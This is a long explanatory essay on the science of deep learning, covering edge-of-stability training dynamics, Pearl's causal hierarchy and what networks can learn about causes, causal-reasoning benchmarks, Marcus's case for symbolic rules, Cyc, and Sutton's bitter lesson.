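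In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks the curvature of the loss adapts to the step size. Textbooks had taken the curvature as given and advised choosing a small enough step. The researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the data at every step, and tracked the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For every step size η they chose, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. They called this regime the edge of stability. By the textbook rule, training should have been about to diverge, but the loss kept falling.

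A loss with two weights, ½vw², shows what prevents the explosion. The weight v is the curvature with respect to w. The slope with respect to v is ½w², so each step with η = 0.1 lowers v by 0.05w². If v starts at 21 and w at 0.1, the swings in w at first grow by 10% a step while v barely changes. But bigger swings lower v faster, and by the time they reach about 1.5, v has dropped below 20 and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, something then pushes the sharpness up again, the swings return, and the sharpness hovers around 2/η.

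Cohen and colleagues later described the whole path of training as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature, and their predictions closely matched real networks. The step size therefore affects both how fast training reaches a solution and which solution it finds. Researchers have not yet explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The account is also most complete for training on all the data at once, whereas developers of large models use batches and optimisers like Adam. It is unclear how much flatter solutions help with new data. Wilson says they tend to be easier to compress, but that it is easy to construct cases where a flatter solution generalises no better.

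### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues regard results like these as the beginnings of one science, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence that it is emerging. Some simplified networks, such as deep linear ones, have exact solutions. Limits such as infinite width make large networks easier to analyse. Simple laws describe overall quantities like loss and sharpness. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. Finally, different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

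The last of these is the least settled. Researchers report that separately trained networks develop similar internal representations, but the degree of similarity depends heavily on how they measure it. In physics, Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for planets summarized measurements long before anyone derived them, and Simon and colleagues expect scaling laws to be derived eventually too. They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in daily practice, and that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

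Many practitioners would agree with that and are more pessimistic about theory. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, says in the interview that people in deep learning have long considered theory useless or pointless. Simon answers that large laboratories now have whole teams measuring how hyperparameters should change with scale, and that a reliable exponent on a graph is already a primitive theory. Simon and colleagues also count optimisers such as Muon and SOAP among the benefits of theory. Sceptics reply that maximal update parameterisation is the only notable success, and that engineers could have reached it by measurement or by rough arguments like the one about adding up a neuron's inputs. They have a point about the order of events, because researchers observed scaling laws and the edge of stability before explaining them, and the explanations are still incomplete.

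Theorists may also be studying the wrong thing. Networks can't generalise on arbitrary data, so their success must depend on some structure in the data, and on this view the field lacks a theory of data. The random-label experiment supports this, since Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels. But the learner's inductive bias matters too, as it did with the six points on the sine curve. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn. Cagnetta's derivation is a good example of why, since it combines statistics of text with an assumption about how networks learn.

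Others object that a model's behavior is what matters, and that equations about weights are too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. Even a complete learning mechanics might therefore predict a model's loss precisely without predicting whether the model will lie to a user in an untested situation.

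Finally, AI systems may work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human scientists are more likely to make the breakthroughs with AI's help, but this is a guess about the pace of AI progress and could easily be wrong. They argue more convincingly that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand themselves. If an AI found a theory that no person could follow, developers still could not explain their own methods.

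## Can data alone teach a system about causes?

Judea Pearl's criticism concerns what the systems learn from rather than what their builders understand, so even a complete theory of training would not answer it. A network trained on observations learns which things go together. Someone who wants to act needs to know what will happen if they change something, and they can't always work that out from observations, because two worlds in which the same things go together can respond differently to the same action.

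### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what one observation suggests about another, such as how likely a patient who took a drug is to have survived. The second, doing, covers the effects of an action, such as giving the drug to everybody. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it.

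The notation separates the first two. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to occur. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X occur, regardless of what would normally determine X. To calculate it, one takes a description of how every variable gets its value, replaces the rule for X with the forced value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Suppose that in model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies it 90% of the time. In model B, X always copies a hidden fair coin and Y copies the same hidden coin 90% of the time, so X has no effect on Y. In both models, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases, both 0 in another 45%, and different in the remaining 10%. P(Y=1 | X=1) is therefore 0.9 in both, and no amount of observing X and Y could tell the models apart. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 in model A and only 0.5 in model B, where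 Y still follows the hidden coin.

A network trained to predict Y from X would be right 90% of the time under either model. If people then began to set X themselves, its accuracy would stay at 90% under model A and fall to 50% under model B. Acting on a system can therefore cause a distribution shift.

An experiment can distinguish A from B, but it can't answer every question about what would have happened otherwise. Y can match X 90% of the time in at least two ways. Y might take X's value, with an error that flips it in 10% of cases. Or Y might take X's value 80% of the time and otherwise follow a separate fair coin, which matches X half the time. Every experiment on X gives the same results for both. But if X and Y were both 1, would Y still have been 1 had X been 0? The answer is always no with the flipping error, but yes in one case out of nine with the separate coin.

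*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which observing patients and intervening on them lead to opposite conclusions about a drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks effective. Yet if everybody took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

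### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal model, even complete information about one of the three levels leaves some questions at a higher level open. A causal model here is a finite set of variables, each determined by other variables and random background factors, without loops. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth spread of possibilities has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, since for every model, another one produces the same observations but responds differently to some action, as B does for A.

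The theorem rules out a method that takes only passive observations, assumes nothing about how they arose and still answers every question about actions correctly. More data or computing power wouldn't help. A symbolic program or a human statistician with the same observations would face the same limit as a deep learning system.

Observations can answer causal questions when they are combined with assumptions. In the drug example, a researcher could get the right answer from the patients' records by assuming that blood pressure is the only factor related to survival that doctors use to choose the treatment. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the other patients, about 2% survive with it and 31% without it. About 24% of all patients have high blood pressure, and weighting each group's survival rates by its share of patients gives 25%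 survival with the drug and 40% without it, the same result an experiment would give. But the researcher couldn't check the assumption from those records alone. If the drug itself raised blood pressure, the same calculation could be badly wrong.

### Pearl's case against relying on data

Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, contrasts "data fitting" with "data interpreting", which uses data to learn about the processes that produced them. He describes a lecturer who told an approving audience that all knowledge comes from observed data, including the knowledge people inherit through culture and genes. Taken to extremes, this view suggests starting with a simple network, akin to an amoeba, and letting it learn until it becomes an Einstein. Pearl allows that evolution may have worked this way, but he thinks it is a bad strategy for research.

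One of his reasons is that evolution is slow and many urgent problems come with little data. When COVID-19 broke out, people had to interpret sparse reports from unreliable sources using existing models of how epidemics spread. A causal model also helps to decide which data to collect, because it predicts what each possible experiment would reveal. Another reason is that how a system stores its knowledge limits the questions it can answer. For example, a complete table of P(Y | X) cannot give P(Y | do(X)) without additional information linking the two. Finally, the people who use the answers think in terms of cause and effect, so researchers need to understand that language whatever methods they use.

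Pearl therefore wants a hybrid in which human-made models of how data arise guide the fitting. He and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio discussed by e-mail whether causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning, or whether machine learning is a supplement to causal reasoning. Pearl held the second view. He compared discovering causes from data to finding a needle in a haystack, which he thought probably impossible "if you haven't seen a needle before".

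The hierarchy theorem supports only part of this. It implies that causal knowledge has to come from something besides passive observation, but not that a person has to write it down. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that systems can't do if they learn only associations. That may well be correct, but it may not apply to a system that runs experiments or reads about other people's experiments.

### Learning by acting

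An agent that sets X itself and records Y collects evidence about doing. After 100 trials with X forced to 1, it would see Y equal to 1 about 90 times in model A and about 50 times in model B. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves put reinforcement learning at the level of doing. A language model can also get such evidence when it writes a program during training and a computer runs it, because the result is an effect of the model's own action.

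This is a good answer to the claim that deep learning can only fit observations. It helps less in medicine or economics, where nobody will let an agent prescribe drugs at random or raise interest rates as an experiment. Trials also provide evidence only about the actions the agent tried, in the conditions where it tried them, and they don't settle questions like the one about the separate coin.

### Learning causes from text

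Language models also learn from text, which contains the results of many experiments. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that temperature falls with altitude. A researcher could infer this from measurements and suitable assumptions, or read it in Wikipedia. The paper calls this a possible "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. The Wikipedia sentence is observed data to a model in training, but it describes what happens when someone climbs a mountain.

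Even so, Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models are not causal. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the answer was in the training text and repeating it reduced the training loss. They don't prove this, and they admit that tracing the relevant facts through the training data is probably infeasible. They also asked several models 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 9 right, and all 20 when the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-4 got all 20 right without examples, but the researchers suspected that its training data included the questions, which they had already published.

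Learning a causal fact from a book is not a defect, since most people learned that smoking causes cancer in much the same way. The more serious worry is that a system limited to reciting text will be unable to handle anything nobody has written about, and will repeat false claims as readily as true ones. The important question is therefore whether a system can also learn how to find out what causes what.

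In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in an artificial world with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new random set of causal links between them. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what followed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert from records of these episodes, without acting itself. In all of those records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

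The researchers then let the network act in worlds where the best way to raise E was through D. It ran the experiments, used the new link and scored close to the maximum. Its actions matched the expert's better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In another version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the network correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen the expert test.

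These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the records showed the expert's interventions and the network made its own when tested. A follow-up confirmed that the network needed to intervene rather than just observe. But the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a system trained only on records can do no more than repeat causal facts. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could extend a strategy of experimenting to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations. The worlds in these experiments were small and the expert experimented flawlessly, whereas the internet contains many bad experiments.

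### What robustness requires

A separate question is whether a system could do without causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure how well the agent copes by its regret, the gap between its average score and the best possible one.

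A bet on models A and B shows how such a proof can work. Someone forces X to be 1 and, with probability q, also forces Y to be 0. The agent is told q but sees neither X nor Y. It then guesses Y and scores a point if it is right. If p is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), then Y is 1 with probability (1 − q)p. A perfect agent guesses 1 as long as this probability is above a half, so it switches to 0 when q passes 1 − 1/(2p). In model A, where p is 0.9, it switches when q passes about 44%. In model B, where p is 0.5, it switches as soon as q is above zero.

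An observer who raises q and watches for the switch can therefore calculate p without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent gives an approximate answer. If its regret is never more than 0.02 points, it must switch when the probability of Y is between 0.49 and 0.51, which puts the observer's estimate for model A between 0.88 and 0.92. Richens and Everitt's algorithm also looks for the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes, and recovers every causal link among the variables that affect the score. Their theorem depends on several assumptions:

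- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its score. This covers diagnosis from a scan but not driving a car, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax it.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some shifts require a different decision.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every variable, including hidden ones, and under every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to 1 or reversing it.
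- The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because coping with an unannounced shift is at least as hard.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the environment is not one of the rare cases where the probabilities cancel so exactly that a causal link never affects the best decision.

The proof supports Pearl's belief that robust systems need causal knowledge, but not the further idea that people must provide it, because the proof applies to any agent, however it was built or trained. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust one. If the training data can't distinguish A from B, no training method can reliably produce an agent that handles both. An observer can calculate the causal model from the agent's choices, but that doesn't mean the network contains a diagram that a person could read and correct.

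Low regret under every intervention is also an extremely demanding condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less causal knowledge, but still some. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess those patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

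### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They consider goals that consist of up to n steps in order, and agents that achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

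√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. For example, a button might turn on a lamp with an unknown probability. The agent must press it 100 times and choose beforehand whether to aim for at most k flashes or more than k. A capable agent picks the likelier result, so the value of k at which its choice changes indicates the probability.

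The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent sees everything relevant and can get from any state to any other. A 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents that optimize only for the next step, since such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

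This kind of world model requires less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. If X and Y change at the same moment, an agent that knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes can plan perfectly without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X. It would need to know the direction only if someone interfered with one of them directly. An agent could therefore be good at many tasks in a familiar environment and still fail when that environment shifts. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

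### Testing language models on causes

One popular test, CLadder, uses a program to generate yes-or-no questions about seeing, doing and imagining. When Jin and colleagues released it in 2023, they thought language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes. Scores have since risen sharply. On 100 questions in *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 got 92.0% right and OpenAI's o3-mini 92.2%, both well above GPT-4.

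These scores are poor evidence. Many of CLadder's questions give two probabilities and ask whether an action would make a result more likely, and Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, averaged 87% after learning from superficial features of the questions. When the researchers removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though the questions no longer contained enough information to work out the answers properly.

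Clarke and colleagues think that CLadder's questions were probably in the models' training data and that the models learned shortcuts. They showed that this was possible by training four open models on 16,000 of the questions, which raised their scores from 52–64% to over 94%. Models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar set of questions from a different source. A score of 92% on CLadder is therefore no reason to think that the models can reason about causes, though these results don't prove that they can't.

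Language models still do worse on questions about what would have happened otherwise than on questions about causes stated in a text. In *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro identified 93.5% of stated causal relations correctly, close to the human score of 95.8%. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, Qwen3-Next-Thinking scored 72.5%, while people scored 91.0%. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked for open-ended accounts of how events would have unfolded if something had been different, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100.

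Tests in which an AI agent investigates an unfamiliar system are more informative, because the agent can't simply recite the answer. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents on hidden causal models, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the time, while the next three models passed between 73% and 79%. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair a production system whose output had dropped, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. Each agent could run 15 experiments and had about 25 controls to choose from. The controls had realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so general knowledge was an unreliable guide. To pass, an agent had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes.

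GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with downloadable weights passed in less than 4%. The table gives the percentage of systems that the three best agents fixed, whether or not they explained the causes correctly.

| What makes the system hard to fix | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
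| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| One control improves the reported output but not the real one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In some systems the correlation points in the wrong direction, as it did for the drug that looked excellent in the records. GPT-6 Astra fixed more than half of these systems without any memorized facts about them to repeat, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat causal facts. Agents that had tried a working fix almost always recommended it. The leading models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination, while most of the open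 models tested a useful control on its own in fewer than half the systems.

Deciding what to test also seems to be a separate ability from answering a causal question someone else has posed. On such questions, with data available, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra only 62%. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* describes a similar weakness in a drone-design game. The agents studied the drones that came back and improved their designs, but rarely worked out why those drones had survived.

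The failures in ACED also show that these models don't meet the condition of the theorem about robust agents. The theorem applies to agents with low regret under every intervention, and these models can hardly ever repair a system with two independent causes. It therefore gives no reason to think they have a complete causal model of the systems they work on. Experiments have to establish, case by case, how much they have learned about causes.

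## Should knowledge be built in by hand?

Pearl wants people to give learning systems a description of causes. Gary Marcus says, more broadly, that the systems must be able to represent and apply rules of every kind. He has argued since the 1990s that ordinary neural networks learn something narrower than a rule.

### Rules over variables

The variables in the rule y = x + 2 can stand for any number, so someone who knows the rule can apply it to 48,117 without having seen that number before. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) calls this symbol manipulation and says it needs four things: variables, the values they can take, a way to temporarily assign a value to a variable, and operations that work the same way on every value. Nearly all software relies on it. A programmer who writes a loop doesn't have to test it for every possible number of repetitions. Marcus contrasts this with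 a learned arithmetic system that could correctly add six or fewer ones but failed on seven or more.

Marcus thinks people have this ability almost from birth. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants three-word sequences that all followed the same pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then heard sequences made entirely of new words and showed more interest in those with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe". They had apparently learned a pattern that didn't depend on the words.

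Besides rules over variables, Marcus thinks a mind needs structured representations, like the phrases inside a sentence, and the ability to keep track of particular individuals as well as kinds of thing. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) treats these three requirements as separate hypotheses, any of which could be true without the others.

### Copying binary numbers

In a test that Marcus published in 1998, a network learns to copy binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and then has to copy odd ones. People who have seen a few examples, such as 0010 and 1010, easily copy 1111, but the network typically answers 1110.

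Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran a very simple version with five inputs, one for each digit, connected directly to five outputs. As in the one-weight network y = wx, the slope for each weight is proportional to its input. The last digit is 0 in every training example, so the slope for every weight from that input is zero, however large the error. Gradient descent therefore leaves those weights at their random starting values.

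Suppose each output is a weighted sum of the input digits, and the trained network receives 00011. It has learned a weight of about 1 from the fourth digit to the fourth output, so it copies that digit correctly. The correct last output was always 0 during training, so the weights from the first four digits to that output have shrunk to about 0. The last output therefore depends almost entirely on the untrained weight from the last digit. If that weight started at 0.1, the output is about 0.1, which rounds to 0, and the network outputs 00010.

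Mitchell and Bowers trained the network on all 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested it on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs, it averaged 100% correct on the even numbers and 12% on the odd ones, and its successes on the odd numbers depended on lucky starting weights. Extra layers don't help, because the weights leaving the last input still have a slope of zero. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) gives a formal proof of this kind of failure and also finds that adding layers doesn't overcome it.

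But the training data don't determine the right answer. "Copy every digit" and "copy the first four digits and end with 0" both fit all 16 examples, just as the sine and the polynomial both fitted six points. People choose the first rule because they assume all the positions work alike. Mitchell and Bowers point out that people would struggle too if each position had its own arbitrary symbols, so that !h*7@ became 8j?:y. They would have no basis for guessing what an unfamiliar last symbol should become.

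Mitchell and Bowers then built the missing assumption into a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. Whatever the network learns from the first four digits also applies to the fifth, and it copied every odd number correctly. The way inputs are encoded also matters. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) considers rules such as "the two letters must match". A network can't extend such a rule to letters it has never seen if each letter has its own separate input, but it partly can if the encoding describes letters by features they share.

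So Marcus was right about the standard network, and his 2020 paper limits the claim to networks "of certain sorts". Convolution solved the problem without symbols or written rules. But it worked because a person knew the positions were alike and chose a design to match, which also builds in knowledge by hand.

### New verbs in old commands

Language poses the same problem in a more natural form. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested networks on an artificial language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command translates into a sequence of actions; for example, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test.

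| Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which the network had seen only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which the network had seen only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks did much better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP appeared in training only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni examined a network's internal representations and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" wasn't close to any other command. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) points to this as the source of the failure, since a network that relies on similarity can't treat "jump" as a verb if its representation doesn't resemble those of other verbs.

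With 32 different combinations of "jump" added to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.4%. The networks could learn how the verb combines with other words, but they needed dozens of examples where a person would need one. One network executed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors showed that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

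Six years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) largely solved the problem of new words by changing the training. Lake and Baroni used a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with no built-in symbols. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. In each episode the network saw some examples and then had to interpret new phrases, so it could reduce its loss only by working out that episode's rules.

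Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people on a language that neither had seen. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "wif" a green one, "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. People interpreted new phrases correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people make them. When the network from the best training run gave its most likely answers, it got everything right.

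On the "jump" test, a similar method cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network failed every time on SCAN's longer sequences, and on new sentence structures in another test. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the phrases are new. They refuted the idea that a network needs built-in symbols to use a new word systematically, but they also put a good deal of human knowledge into the choice of training tasks. For SCAN, they shuffled the meanings of words between episodes, which required knowing which words are interchangeable.

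### A third generation of AI

*迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), by the Tsinghua University computer scientists Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), proposes joining the two traditions. In the paper's account, the first generation of AI combined knowledge, algorithms and computing power, and the second replaced knowledge with data. The third would use all four. An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, followed in 2023. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) recommends the same combination for language models.

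Zhang Bo and his co-authors mainly criticise deep learning for being fragile and opaque. In one of their examples, a network recognises a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After the researchers add noise too faint for a person to see, the network classifies the picture as a dog with 99.99% confidence. In another example, a neuron that helps a network identify birds responds to a fragment of a bird's head, and just as strongly to similar fragments in altered pictures of people and beer bottles. The researchers think such networks learn recurring patches instead of meaningful parts, like legs and tails, that could be combined into an idea of the whole animal.

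They describe two ways to build knowledge into an AI system. The first keeps two systems, a network for perception and a symbolic system for reasoning, and uses knowledge to guide the translation between them. The second turns everything, including words and written facts, into lists of numbers that a single network can process. The second way is faster, but it inherits the weaknesses of deep learning, so people have to add knowledge in other ways, such as an extra term in the loss.

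Deep learning is fragile, but there is little evidence that adding knowledge would fix this. Zhang Bo and colleagues describe their own laboratory's defences against misleading noise, which include a network that cleans up pictures and a group of networks trained to make different mistakes. Neither uses facts or rules about animals. The researchers also acknowledge that people still had to extract most of symbolic AI's knowledge by hand, and they compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

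### What Cyc cost

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language, so that a program could reason with it and eventually learn more by reading. In 1986 he thought the job would take at least 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work and contained tens of millions of facts and rules. Companies and government agencies used it, but it still could not learn most of what it needed by itself.

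Exceptions accounted for part of the work. "Birds fly" is false of penguins, newly hatched chicks and birds with broken wings, and somebody has to write down each exception or a more careful rule. Rules for different settings can also contradict each other. Vampires don't exist, but a program that answers questions about *Dracula* has to reason as though they do. Cyc's builders therefore divided its knowledge into contexts, and then had to decide which context each fact belonged in.

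Reasoning also took a lot of computation. If 1,000 rules could apply at each step, there are a billion possible chains of three steps. A general-purpose method was far too slow for a collection of Cyc's size, so the engineers wrote over a thousand specialised reasoning modules. And before Cyc could use its knowledge to answer a question in ordinary language, a person or a program had to translate the question into Cyc's formal language, which takes common sense. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is hard for the same reason.

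Language models now answer most everyday questions of this kind without anyone having written the facts down for them. To show that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, lacked common sense, Marcus used a puzzle in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Leading chatbots have long been able to solve puzzles like this one. But a person can find a false statement in Cyc and delete it, which is an advantage Marcus cares about.

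### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks projects like Cyc are a mistake that researchers keep repeating. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of four fields:

- In chess, researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.
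- In Go, researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search. Programs succeeded about 20 years later than in chess, once they combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges and particular shapes. Modern networks use little more than convolution and perform much better.

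He finds the same pattern in each. Researchers build in what they know, and this helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning that uses far more computing power. This happens because computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A learning method can use the extra power to improve, but handwritten rules don't get better with it.

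Marcus objects that Sutton's examples are closed problems, such as games and labelling pictures, while common sense is open-ended. That was a fair criticism in 2020, but language models have since given Sutton a fifth, much more open-ended example. His generalization from these examples has other weak points, though. He picked the cases, and even the first, chess, is less clear than he suggests. Zhang Bo and colleagues list human knowledge as the first ingredient of Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer. Search was decisive, but Deep Blue's rules also drew on 700,000 games by masters, and masters helped to tune some 6,000 numbers that it used to judge positions.

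The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that people still build in their knowledge, now by designing the network, choosing how to train it and labelling the data. Convolution builds in the human idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, and Brooks thinks it would be absurdly wasteful to make a network learn this from scratch. He also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network couldn't reliably recover an object's colour from the pixels. Collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it would, in his view, be as much work as building the knowledge in.

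Brooks is right that learning from data doesn't remove the human contribution. The convolutional network that copied odd numbers and the 100,000 miniature languages are both good examples. Sutton would count convolution among the permitted exceptions, but he also says researchers should stop building in ideas about symmetries, and convolution is one of those ideas. However, the human contribution has become less specific. Developers now use much the same transformer for text, pictures and code, whereas Cyc's engineers had to write about penguins and vampires separately. Brooks also wanted to count the total cost, including electricity and the price of training, and following the bitter lesson has been very expensive by that measure.

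By 2025 Sutton had doubts about language models too. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that they have no real goal in the world. They use enormous computing power, as he had recommended, but they also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge, which will run out. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson. Marcus took the interview as a sign that Sutton had come to agree with him. Both think imitating text isn't enough, but Sutton wants even less built-in knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of what Marcus wants.

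### Systems that propose and check

Many of the most successful systems of 2025 and 2026 combine a network that proposes answers with an explicit program that checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The network suggests steps, and a search program explores the promising ones. AlphaProof learned largely by attempting millions of problems, with the checker's results as the reward. Lean also checked several of the famous proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

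AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, works in a similar way on programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, another program runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best previous method, from 1969, takes 49. Ordinary coding assistants use a looser form of this method when they write a program, run it and correct the errors.

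A checker makes an unreliable network much more useful. Suppose a network solves a hard problem on one attempt in 100, and its attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once, but without a checker nobody would know which of the 500 answers to believe.

Marcus can fairly count these systems as support for his view, because Lean's rules are operations over variables and apply to new formulas as well as familiar ones. He had already classed AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, as a hybrid because it combined networks with a symbolic search tree, and he noted that the networks alone played worse. Sutton also counts AlphaGo's success as support for his view, since search is one of his two general methods. Both are right about the program, because a system can manipulate symbols without containing much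 human knowledge of its subject.

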